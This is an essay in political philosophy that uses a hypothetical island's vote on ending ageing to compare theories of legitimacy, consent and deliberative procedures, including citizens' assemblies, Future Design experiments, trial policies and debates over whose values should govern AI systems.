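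On the island, the test applies to the case for the procedure, so Ana can reject the plan and still accept that elections do better than coin tosses and favour nobody. The officials' case fails the test because a qualified citizen can doubt their prediction. The test's results depend heavily on who counts as qualified, since almost any plan will pass if the officials may dismiss Ana's attachment to a natural lifespan as a disqualifying confusion, and almost none will if nobody's objection is ever disqualified.

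Pettit objects to every theory that bases legitimacy on the benefits a ruler provides. He draws on the republican tradition, in which a slave with a gentle master is still a slave, because everything the slave enjoys depends on the master's will. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) adds that a virtuous master is hardly better than a merely kind one, since virtue can lapse and power tends to corrupt it.

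Pettit thinks power over someone is harmless when that person controls it. Suppose Ana wants to stop taking impulsive trips, so she gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. He can then keep her at home, but only on her terms. Citizens can't each set the state's terms, but they can share equally in controlling it through elections, courts, protest and a constitution. By Pettit's test, they have enough control if someone who loses can regard the decision as tough luck, like bad weather, and has no reason to resent it as someone else's will imposed on her.

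The company fails this test however good its motives. The commission may fail it too, despite the 80 votes. Pettit recalls that a foreigner in ancient Rome could agree to become a slave in order to live there, and was still a slave despite having agreed. Likewise, if nobody can question or dismiss the commission, it is the islanders' master even though they voted for it.

The party does best, but nobody can reverse the plan, and that counts against it. Someone who dislikes a tax can campaign to repeal it. Ana can't campaign to get her old life back, so she has less reason to call the result tough luck. Still, an irreversible decision can be legitimate, as when a government floods a valley for a reservoir. Even if the plan is legitimate, Pettit thinks the 65 may keep objecting, provided they fight it from within the system, which can include openly breaking a law and accepting the punishment.

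| Theory | Elected party | Commission | Company | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure proceduralism | Legitimate | Legitimate if its procedures were fair | Illegitimate | Illegitimate |
| Instrumentalism | Legitimate if the results are good | Same | Same | Same |
| Estlund | Legitimate if qualified citizens could accept the election as fair and fairly reliable | Legitimate if they could accept the commission on those terms | Illegitimate | Illegitimate, even if they are right |
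| Pettit | Legitimate if citizens share control, though permanence is a problem | Illegitimate unless citizens can challenge and replace it | Illegitimate | Illegitimate, even if they are right |

The poll is not decisive under any of the four theories. An instrumentalist could treat it as evidence about whether the plan is good, and Pettit could treat it as a sign that citizens are losing control of their government.

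### Representatives who see the poll

Whether the party should go ahead after seeing the poll depends partly on what representatives are for. A delegate does what her voters tell her, while a trustee uses her own judgement and answers for it at the next election. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, saying that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his hard work. Sweden's parliament acted like trustees in 1963, when it approved driving on the right despite the referendum.

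A delegate on the island would have conflicting instructions, because the voters chose a programme that contains the plan but told pollsters they oppose it. One reason to follow the programme is that people knew their votes would count. But if the three proposals were equally popular among the party's 51 voters, 17 of them opposed this one and voted for the party because of the other two.

A trustee can justify ignoring the poll only if voters can correct her mistakes. They could vote her out for ending ageing, but that would not reverse the change. Pettit distinguishes representatives who may bargain as hard as they like for their own side from those who must argue from considerations that matter to everyone. A bargainer could support ending ageing in return for a bridge in her district, but a trustee who had to give reasons to the whole island could not make that trade. Having to give such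 reasons would protect Ana a little, even though her side still lost.

### Consent that nobody has given

The officials rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were better informed. Actual consent has more obvious moral force, but states can hardly ever get it from everyone. If a law needed every citizen's agreement, any one person could block it. Locke allowed for tacit consent, which some people think citizens give by staying in a country. Pettit answers that people can't freely leave unless some acceptable country will let them in. If ageing ended everywhere, people who objected to that would have no acceptable country to move to.

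Hypothetical consent seems to justify some actions when the people affected can't be asked. Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient because she would almost certainly agree. If she wakes up and refuses, they have to stop, even if they are sure that a medical degree would change her mind. Unlike the unconscious patient, the islanders can be asked, and 65 of them have refused.

The officials may say that the opponents are misinformed. Suppose 40 of the 65 oppose the plan only because they expect the extra years to be frail. The officials could tell them the truth. If all 40 then changed their minds, 75 citizens would support the plan, and the officials wouldn't need to appeal to what people would think. The other 25 would still oppose it knowing the facts. To count those 25 as consenting, the officials have to predict that their values will change, and Ana's later gladness showed that such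 a change proves little when the outcome itself produces it.

People can wrong someone even when they correctly predict what she would choose. González-Ricoy imagines a group of friends who win a hiking weekend and invite everyone except Julie, because she hates hiking. She would have said no, but she is offended that nobody asked. Her friends judged her preferences correctly and still put their judgement in place of hers. If the officials are right about what Ana would want, they have done the same to her over something much more important.

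Rousseau went further than the officials in thinking that when citizens vote under the right conditions, the losers are merely mistaken about the general will, which is also their own. Pettit finds this doctrine of a person's "true" will dubious, and says the losers often have good reason to suspect the majority of serving its own interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes thought that even a ruler whom people promise to obey because he threatens them is as legitimate as one they choose, as long as he protects them.

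Estlund's more modest proposal, which he calls normative consent, is that a person's refusal may not count if it would be wrong for her to refuse. For example, after a plane crash, a flight attendant can give orders to an unhurt passenger even if he would rather not help the injured. The same reasoning might justify emergency measures against a plague. To justify ending ageing, the officials would have to show that Ana wrongs somebody by wanting to grow old.

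### How majority support affects people's judgements

Political scientists have tested how much majority support affects citizens' judgements of legitimacy. In late 2018, researchers asked 4,176 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain for their views on subjects such as refugees and environmental protection, then had them rate invented European Union decisions on those subjects. The researchers randomly varied whether each decision was described as having the support of most EU citizens and of most people in the respondent's country, how the EU's institutions had voted, and whether the EU had consulted the public. Each person rated five decisions from 1 (not at all legitimate) to 7 (very legitimate), which gave 20,880 ratings.

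| Feature of the decision | Change in rating | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| It matched the respondent's own view | +1.54 | 0.87 |
| Both majorities supported it, compared with both opposing it | +0.35 | 0.20 |
| The respondent's own government voted against it | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| The EU had consulted the public | no significant effect | |

People's own opinions therefore mattered more than four times as much as the two majorities together. But the majorities had about the same effect on people who disliked a decision as on people who liked it. The effect was larger among people who had been slow to state their views, so the researchers think people without firm opinions take majority support as a hint that a decision is sound. In a related survey experiment, *Enforcement and public opinion* (2024), people who had learned how widely their compatriots supported independent courts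 considered EU sanctions over the rule of law more legitimate.

If the island is similar, Ana probably thinks the plan is illegitimate mainly because she dislikes it, and learning that 64 others agree with her would make only a small difference. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017) also found that people thought a decision was much more acceptable when it went their way. In 28 experiments by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, people who liked the outcome also thought the procedure was fairer.

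This is awkward for González-Ricoy, who cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's conclusion that people judge authorities mainly by how fair their procedures are. But the procedures in the five-country experiment were all variations on normal EU practice. None resembled a company medicating the water supply, so the experiment can't show how people would react to that. It also measures legitimacy in Weber's sense, as a belief, so a government could probably raise its ratings by exaggerating how popular its decisions were, without gaining any more right to make them.

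### People nobody can poll

The poll leaves out everyone who will live on the island later. Emmelhainz (2018), in *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, argues that a democracy must take account of everyone it governs, including people who will be born into the community, because present decisions govern them too. He concludes that a democracy that counts only the living makes decisions that are at best partly legitimate, and compares it to one that counts only a master race. Writing mainly about climate change, he thinks that experts who speak for future people can make a decision more democratic even when it goes against present opinion, but he argues this only for decisions that would otherwise do future people extreme harm.

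The officials might try to extend the argument to ageing. If 10,000 people will live on the island in the coming centuries, 65 opponents look like a tiny minority. But nobody can show which side those future residents would take, since their views would probably depend on whether they grew up with ageing. Both the officials and their opponents could claim their support, and none of them could dismiss a spokesman who misrepresented them.

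There may not even be a definite group to speak for. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that what we do now affects which people will exist. If the plan allows very few births, most of the 10,000 will never be born. Those who are born can hardly complain that a different plan would have been better for them, since they might not have existed under it. Emmelhainz accepts that this is a serious problem for theories that tie legitimacy to harming, coercing or obligating particular people. He thinks we should stop applying those theories to decisions that span generations and go on counting future people.

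Future people's interests are easier to represent than their wills. Whoever lives on the island in 300 years will need clean water, but nobody can say with the same confidence whether they will want to grow old. So concern for them is a much better reason to prevent lasting damage than to choose their way of life. It gives Ana's side no mandate to forbid the treatment forever, either.

Pettit raises a similar worry about a robot ruler designed to do everything the citizens want. He thinks that unless later generations can question and end the arrangement, they will be subject to the will of the people who set it up.

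### Handing the decision back

AI researchers have argued about a real version of the company's position. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) writes that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of human-level AI. Since none exists, he thinks a small group may have to take a drastic step to stop anyone from destroying the world with such AI. He agrees that this group must not decide how the future goes. He thinks it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made their morals permanent, and that it would be a tragedy to make ours permanent too. He therefore argues that the group should end the danger and leave the question of how the future goes to a process in which values can develop. He writes that if the group does this correctly, "it shouldn't matter who does the job".

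One commenter on the essay calls this false because no process is neutral. The same people's values could develop in many directions, depending on where reflection starts and how it proceeds, so whoever picks the process influences the result. The commenter doesn't object to that influence and only wants researchers to admit it. A defender of the essay expects people to agree on the most important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and thinks the universe is big enough for people with different tastes to live differently. The commenter replies that the worry was more about applying different procedures to the same people than about differences between people. Soares himself guesses that Yudkowsky's extrapolation procedure would give much the same result for him alone as for all of humanity.

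If Soares is right that three rival companies would all hand the question to the same process and get the same result, the outcome would not depend on which of them acted. But the public would still have no control over whether a company acted, whether it kept its promise, or which process it chose. Soares expects people able to solve the technical problem to be wise enough to give the power back, but everyone else would be relying on what Pettit calls a virtuous master.

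The emergency itself gives Soares a better argument. In the preface to *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter writes that failing to protect people from a potential catastrophe is a distinct source of illegitimacy. If a disaster is close and nobody else can prevent it, a private group might be justified in intervening, much as a passer-by may break down the door of a burning house. But the passer-by doesn't gain the right to decide who lives there afterwards. So even if the emergency justifies the drastic step, the group needs some other justification for choosing the process that follows.

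### Whose values AI systems should follow

A related dispute is about who should choose the norms that engineers train into the AI systems people already use. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares leaving the choice to experts in ethics with leaving it to the people affected.

One argument for the democratic option is that large groups judge well. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, a serious possibility when they are judging an unfamiliar future, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that the same theorem could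 support a panel of experts. They also point out that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, while many people favour democracy here because they doubt that there is one.

Another argument is that imposing norms on people is coercive, and that only a democratic decision could justify it. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument needs four claims: that an AI system's norms can coerce its users, that such coercion would be unjustified without a democratic procedure, that such a procedure would justify it, and that experts cannot avoid the coercion. They see problems with each. An assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can use a different assistant or buy the meat themselves. Democratic procedures also rest on assumptions that some people may reject, such as equal votes, so the procedures need some other justification. And the norms that everyone can agree on may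 be too minimal to regulate anything. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation and preventing any one company's AI from becoming unavoidable.

That last safeguard works for shopping assistants because Ana could switch to a different one. It doesn't work for the island, where she would have no other future to choose, so the argument from coercion is much stronger in that case.

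Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue against training AI on people's combined preferences at all. They note that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe is never justifiable. They want AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful everywhere, and to adapt to local values only within those limits. They answer the objection that this is undemocratic by saying that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. They also say that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever people a company paid for ratings, whereas anyone can read and dispute a published list of principles.

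Kazeev and Phan make a good point about hidden ratings, but being able to dispute a rule doesn't give people a say in making it. If a legitimate process can produce bad norms, good norms can also come from people with no right to impose them. Kazeev and Phan say their limits express what people aspire to on reflection, which is close to what the island's officials said about Ana. But the limits are much easier to accept than the officials' plan because they mostly concern how an AI system behaves, and an honest and competent assistant could help either side of the argument about ageing.

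### Public buy-in as a condition

In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on their statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number of signatures at over 50,000.

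The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, reports that 73% wanted robust regulation and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want fast development under strict rules.

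Under the statement, public approval is necessary but not sufficient, so a popular but unsafe project would still be forbidden. The statement doesn't specify how strong the support must be or which public must give it. On the island, a bare majority would require 16 of the 65 opponents to change their minds, and a two-thirds majority would require 32. A higher threshold favours the status quo more. A fair reason for some bias of this kind is that people can lift a prohibition later but may not be able to undo superintelligence. But waiting also has drawbacks, particularly for people who are ill now and might have benefited from faster medical research.

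Public buy-in would also be approval for building a technology, not for the society that results. Someone might support superintelligence because she hopes it will cure cancer, and then find it has led to a world she would have voted against. She would be in much the same position as an islander who voted for the commission and learned ten years later what it had decided.

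## Procedures that give people a say and let their views change

If 65 of the island's 100 citizens oppose the plan to end ageing, its supporters could ask again later instead of dropping it or overruling the majority. In the meantime, they could give people time to learn about the plan and argue over it, or let them try it for a while. Governments and companies already use such procedures, mostly for much smaller questions.

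### Texas electricity customers

In the 1990s, the regulator in Texas required electricity companies to take customers' preferences into account when planning future supplies. Most customers had hardly thought about the subject, so an ordinary poll would have recorded little more than guesses. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies therefore held deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what people would think if they were better informed. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, describe the steps:

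1. Pollsters telephoned a random sample of people, asked them about energy, and offered them $150 or $200 to attend a meeting of up to three days.
2. Committees that included environmentalists, consumers and the oil industry agreed on briefing papers with the main arguments on each side.
3. About 200 people came to each meeting. They discussed the options in groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator, and put questions to panels of experts.
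4. At the end, they answered the original questions again.

Across the eight polls, the share willing to pay something extra for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%. Many would pay only a little, though in Houston a majority said they would pay at least $6.50 more a month, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998). Before the meetings, more than half wanted their company to pursue renewable energy ahead of anything else, but that share fell in many of the polls. The share who put energy efficiency first rose in all eight. Luskin and colleagues think participants had learned that renewables were still expensive and couldn't meet most demand. In the first three polls, support for building fossil fuel plants also rose.

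Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) found in *Listening to Customers* that people's choices between energy sources changed much more than their values, which stayed roughly the same except that low cost became somewhat less important. Most participants were like Yudkowsky's Fred, who wanted the diamond all along but was wrong about which box it was in. The Texas polls are good evidence that a few days of discussion can correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want. They give much less reason to expect that Ana would stop believing a life needs an ending.

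Only about 8% of the people the pollsters tried to reach ended up at a meeting. Those who came had much the same policy views as the other people interviewed, but nobody knows what the people who refused the first interview thought. The polls also had no control group. Luskin and colleagues thought it unlikely that a few eloquent experts had swayed the participants, because 231 experts took part, none appeared at all eight meetings, and the results were similar everywhere. That is a good argument about the experts, but a slant common to all the briefing papers would also have produced similar results everywhere. Lehr and colleagues also point out that people spend less on such things than they tell pollsters they will.

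According to the National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas*, the results surprised the companies and state officials, and no law obliged the companies to follow them. But the companies had paid for the polls and knew that the regulator was watching. They invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state legislature required electricity suppliers to use some renewable energy. By 2003, Texas had added more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity. It would probably have built some of that anyway, because the state is windy and wind farms received federal tax credits.

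### Ireland's assembly and the referendum

In 1983, 66.9% of Irish voters approved a constitutional article that protected the unborn and in effect banned abortion. In 2016, the government gave the question to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, with a Supreme Court judge in the chair. They heard experts on both sides and talked in small groups over five weekends. In April 2017 they voted by secret ballot, with these results from the Citizens' Assembly (2017):

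| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the article in full | 12 for, 79 against |
| Replace or amend the article instead of deleting it | 50 for, 39 against |
| Authorise parliament to make laws on abortion | 51 for, 38 against |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% for |

The 64% of voting members who supported abortion on request disagreed about time limits. About 31% of all voting members wanted it allowed up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, and about 33% wanted a later limit or none.

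The assembly could only make recommendations. A parliamentary committee considered them and also called for the article's removal (Houses of the Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report*, 2017). Politicians then wrote the final proposals, which *The Irish Referendum on Abortion* (de Londras, 2018) describes as considerably more conservative than the assembly's. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change to the constitution.

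That figure is 20 points lower than the 87% of assembly members who voted against keeping the article in full, but the difference doesn't measure how much more liberal the assembly was than the country, because the two votes were on different questions. Someone who wanted an exception only for rape could have voted against keeping the article in full and then voted no in the referendum. On the assembly's question, the gap was small. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* cites a poll from the previous month in which 16% of the public wanted to keep the article as it was, compared with 13% of the assembly.

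The Irish Times' *Assembly vote puts abortion issue back in politicians' hands* noted that the assembly's support for abortion without restriction as to reasons was more of a surprise. The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had abandoned even the pretence of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. In the referendum, two-thirds of voters sided with the assembly on the main issue. That answers part of this charge, but it can't show whether the assembly's experts and papers were balanced.

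The ballots also don't show how much the members changed their minds, because they record only the members' final views. Irish opinion had already been shifting for decades. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020) report in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* that weekly attendance at Mass fell from 90% in 1973 to 30% among voters in their 2018 exit poll. Of voters under 25, 87% voted for the change, compared with 30% of those over 75.

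The exit poll included three factual questions about the assembly. Each correct answer was associated with about 40% higher odds of voting yes, even among people with similar attitudes to abortion. Elkink and colleagues take this as a sign that the assembly made voters more willing to depart from the status quo. But people who trusted the assembly were no more likely to vote yes than people who didn't, which is odd if voters were following its advice. Perhaps voters found its arguments useful without caring who had made them, or perhaps the yes campaign talked about the assembly more than the no campaign did.

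### When members leave the public behind

Ireland modelled its assemblies on two in Canada, whose proposals both failed at referendum. In 2004, an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters approved it, just short of the required 60%, and in a second referendum four years later only 39% did. Ontario's assembly backed a different system by 94 to 8, but only 37% of voters approved it.

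The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that the better an assembly works, the further its members' opinions are likely to move from the public's. Random selection makes the members resemble the public at first, but some change their minds after hearing evidence and arguments that the rest of the public hasn't heard. If the government simply adopts their conclusions, it is asking everyone else to defer to people who now disagree with them and whom they can't vote out.

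Fishkin's answer is that a deliberating group shows what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to deliberate. That is a version of the hypothetical consent that the island's officials relied on, though with much better evidence behind it, because real people have actually thought the matter over. Suppose the island picks 20 citizens at random, of whom 13 oppose the plan at the start and 6 at the end. The officials would have good reason to think that many of the other opponents would also come round. They still couldn't count them as having done so. (With only 20 people, chance alone could also move the result by about 20 percentage points.)

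Ireland dealt with the problem by holding a referendum on a proposal shaped by the assembly's work, so voters who had never attended could reject it. This works when voters can learn the main arguments that the members heard during a campaign of a few months. For a plan as strange as ending ageing, members might need years to reach a settled view, and the more their views changed in that time, the harder it would be to persuade the other citizens.

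### Public consultation on AI

A few AI companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals online. The organisers turned the most widely supported proposals into a list of principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. They trained an experimental model on the public's list, and it performed about as well as a model trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias in tests. The exercise also had a small effect on a commercial model, Claude 3, when Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the list it used for that model.

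In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to compare possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI found that their choices mostly matched its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Where they didn't match, it revised some passages and left others unchanged. By contrast, Anthropic's staff wrote, with comments from outside experts, the constitution that the company published for Claude in January 2026.

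In both consultations, the company wrote the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Even an outside body without binding powers can be hard to keep going. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on a nine-member ethics board that Google set up. Campaigners objected to one member, a conservative who had made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Any cross-section of the public would include many people with views like that member's. Masley doubts that companies should set a model's values by majority opinion, and says a model that reflected the median American would be unsure about evolution.

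Participants in these exercises judged how current systems should answer users. Their answers are very weak evidence of what kind of society they want in 300 years, or of whether they would accept an end to ageing.

### Imaginary future people

All these procedures leave out people who aren't yet alive. Researchers in Japan, led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, have tried to include future people by asking some participants to speak for them. The researchers call this approach Future Design.

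RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) describes the basic experiment, in which three people represent a generation. They choose between option A, which gives them $36 to share, and option B, which gives them $27. A always pays the present group $9 more, but choosing it lowers both amounts by $9 for the next group. Over four generations, the groups receive a total of $90 if they all choose A ($36, $27, $18 and $9) and $108 if they all choose B, which also leaves money for the fifth group to share.

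Only 7 of the 25 groups chose B. The researchers then asked one person in each group to negotiate on behalf of later generations. Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, reviews what happened there and in later versions:

| Place and change in procedure | Chose B without the change | Chose B with it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: one member speaks for the future | 28% | 60% |
| Dhaka: one member speaks for the future | about 30% | about 30% |
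| Dhaka: all members first take the next generation's role | about 30% | over 80% |
| Nepal: the group's reasons are kept for later generations | 64% | 85% |

In the version that worked in Dhaka, all three members of each group first imagined they were the next generation and said what they would want the present one to choose. They then chose again as themselves, and voted if the two answers differed. The article collection *Future Design* summarises another experiment, in which majority voting alone generally didn't lead groups to the sustainable option, but adding discussion and accountability helped.

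The failure in Dhaka suggests that a single spokesperson isn't always enough. The first experiment was also small. With 25 groups, chance could move a result by about 18 percentage points either way. A larger problem for applying the method to strange futures is that everyone in the laboratory knows the next group wants more money, so the spokesperson only has to remind the others. Nobody knows that much about what the islanders of 2300 will want, so someone who speaks for them will probably fall back on her own values.

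Saijo says openly that the method is meant to change people's preferences, which economists usually take as given. A critic might say this steers the result, since people who argue for a position often come to believe it. On the island, it would be fairer to appoint several spokespeople with different guesses about the future, including one who thinks later generations will be glad that people still age.

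The town of Yahaba in northern Japan began using the method in 2015. Some groups of residents represented the present. Others imagined living in the town in 2060, at their current age, and worked out what they would want their predecessors to have done. The two sides then negotiated a shared plan. In discussions about the town's water system, residents who had first wanted lower charges came to support higher ones so that the town could replace old pipes.

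The groups advise the town, but its elected council still decides. The University of Osaka's *Future Design Practices* presents 33 examples from government and industry. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025) describes using the method with municipal policymakers. Wide use is weak evidence that a method leads to better decisions, and it will be decades before anyone can ask Yahaba's actual residents of 2060 what they think.

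### Persuading voters who disagree

Supporters of an unpopular future can also try to win people over in open public debate, where anyone may take part and nobody guarantees balanced information. If they succeed, most people no longer oppose the outcome, so the original problem disappears, and the plan has the ordinary authority of an elected government.

The political theorist Jonathan White thinks parties now set targets for growth or carbon emissions decades ahead, but too seldom describe a different society and the values behind it. That hasn't always been so. Edward Bellamy's 1888 novel *Looking Backward*, about a roughly socialist America in the year 2000, sold more than a million copies. Its admirers built a movement, and the Populist candidate in the 1892 presidential election drew on its ideas.

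White thinks such visions help people see that present arrangements could change, help strangers with different interests act together, and keep supporters going through hard times. Large reforms often make life worse before they make it better, and people who compare this year only with last year will want to turn back. Seeing the hardship as part of a longer story gives people a reason to continue.

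But a vision can make people too patient. White sees it as a strength that values, unlike targets, don't depend on short-term results. That also makes it hard to tell when a project has failed, and leaders can excuse almost any suffering as a stage on the way. White accepts that visions can become dogmas and that leaders may claim special insight into the future. He proposes keeping the principles open to revision and letting ordinary party members help write them. That would probably help, though it depends on leaders accepting revisions they don't like.

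His account of why losers accept elections matters more for Ana. He argues that people accept defeat partly because they expect another chance to win. A vote to end ageing may not leave her side another chance. So the usual reason for accepting defeat is weakest for the plans that would change the most, even when their supporters have persuaded people honestly.

### Trials, expiry dates and second votes

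A trial gives the losers another chance by design. People also need less confidence in a plan beforehand to support a trial of it. Suppose a citizen thinks a plan has probability $p$ of making life one unit better each year for 40 years, and will otherwise make it one unit worse each year. She should support a permanent plan only if $40p > 40(1-p)$, so $p$ must be above 50%. If the island tries the plan for two years and drops it if it goes badly, the condition becomes $40p > 2(1-p)$, so $p$ needs to be only about 5%.

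Ending a trial usually has drawbacks and is sometimes impossible. The table assumes the islanders' estimates of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 77%, so 35 of them support the permanent plan.

| Plan | Probability of success a supporter needs | Supporters out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 50% | 35 |
| Two-year trial that costs nothing to end | 5% | 94 |
| Two-year trial that costs four units to end | 13% | 83 |
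| The same, with an even chance that nobody can end it | 37% | 53 |

A plan that would lose badly as a permanent change could win easily as a trial, without anyone changing their mind about how likely it is to work. Citizens would approve the trial and decide later whether to make the change permanent. Stockholm did roughly this with its congestion charge.

The model assumes that when the trial ends, everyone can see whether the plan worked and agrees on what counts as working. It fits people who are unsure about the consequences. Someone who thinks ending ageing is wrong in itself has no reason to support even a free trial, and someone who expects to be outvoted at the end may reasonably treat the trial as permanent.

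A lot also depends on what happens if nobody acts when the trial ends. If the policy continues until someone repeals it, people's bias towards the status quo now favours it. If it has an expiry date, supporters have to win approval again. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 lapsed after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. But an expiry date can become a formality. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure, and Parliament still renews it annually because no government could now do without the money.

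Some constitutions require a second vote before a change takes effect. In Sweden, parliament normally has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. This protects people against a hasty majority, and voters can remove the politicians who supported the change. But voters have to judge the change before they have lived with it, so this procedure does less than a trial to correct mistaken fears.

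### Trials that nobody can undo

Suppose the islanders agree to end ageing for ten years and then vote on whether to continue. By then, some people will be alive only because of the treatment. Stopping it would condemn them to age and die, and many citizens who disliked the new society would refuse to do that to their neighbours. Very few children will have been born, and some couples will have permanently lost their chance to have any. The citizens will also have changed, as Ana did in the earlier example, so their approval might show only that they had adapted. Hardly anyone would be able to use their legal right to vote no.

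A trial of conscious digital minds would be worse, since ending it might mean killing them all. A trial of a superintelligent AI might remove people's power to end the trial, whatever the law said. Knowledge is also hard to withdraw, because a company that learned how to stop ageing during a trial could sell the treatment abroad afterwards.

Smaller trials avoid some of this. The island could offer the treatment to volunteers in one district and leave births unrestricted everywhere. If the trial ended, the volunteers could keep the treatment, so nobody would have to vote for their deaths. Other islanders would learn whether long lives become dull and whether the old refuse to make room for the young, but not what happens when a whole society stops having children, the part of the plan many of them fear most.

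The approval a trial needs therefore depends on how much of the change people could still undo at the end, including for those who had come to depend on it. If they could undo almost nothing, the vote to begin the trial is the only one that counts, so the plan needs as much support beforehand as a permanent change would, even if it is called a trial.

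## Leaving the final outcome open

Starting a trial that nobody can undo settles the question. Ana and her opponents might still agree on what the island should do before it decides about ageing. Most of them presumably want to avoid a war, to understand the choice better and to stop anyone else from making it for them. Several writers have based plans for humanity's future on agreements like this, in which people agree on the conditions or institutions for making later choices and leave the result open.

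### Safety first, then reflection

Ord's book *The Precipice*, as quoted in *What is existential security*, proposes three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then holds the long reflection, a period of debate about what a good future is. It sets out to achieve its potential only after that debate.

Safety comes first because even a small risk adds up over time. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, and a ten-century period of reflection would carry about a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering one.

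MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to high ground that people lost in the wilderness climb to work out where they should end up.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, the approach of choosing an ideal society and aiming for it. He thinks people in every generation have been confident about their ideal and wrong in ways their descendants found obvious, and he expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent later. He also contrasts viatopia with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time with no larger destination in mind. He sees a lot in favour of this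 approach, but he expects superintelligent AI to bring many huge problems at once. He thinks people will need some idea of where they are going to decide which to tackle first, and whether, for example, to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time and wisdom. Popper's followers could fairly answer that reformers rank problems all the time, and that viatopia has so many parts that those would need ranking too.

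### Goods for almost any society

The parts come from John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction: a wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win over time, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn.

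A good can be useful to almost everyone and still favour one side. More medical knowledge would help all 100 islanders, but the 35 who want to end ageing need it to succeed, while Ana's side would get what it wants if nobody ever learned how to end ageing.

Keeping options open has a similar problem, because no waiting period on this question is neutral between the two sides. If the island bans the treatment for 200 years while it reflects, it can still decide later, but everyone now living there will have grown old and died, which is what Ana wanted and her opponents did not. Allowing the treatment in the meantime would favour her opponents.

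### What approving the waystation commits people to

Suppose that 80 islanders vote for a viatopia anyway, and the reflection ends in a decision to stop ageing. The planners say that the 80 consented to any outcome of the reflection.

Whether a vote for an open-ended process counts as consent to its result depends partly on what the voters knew. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts its risks if the surgeon has explained them. If the planners privately thought there was a 70% chance that reflection would lead to the end of ageing, but talked publicly only about wealth and debate, a yes vote isn't consent to that result. If they published the figure before the vote, people who voted yes can't complain that they weren't warned.

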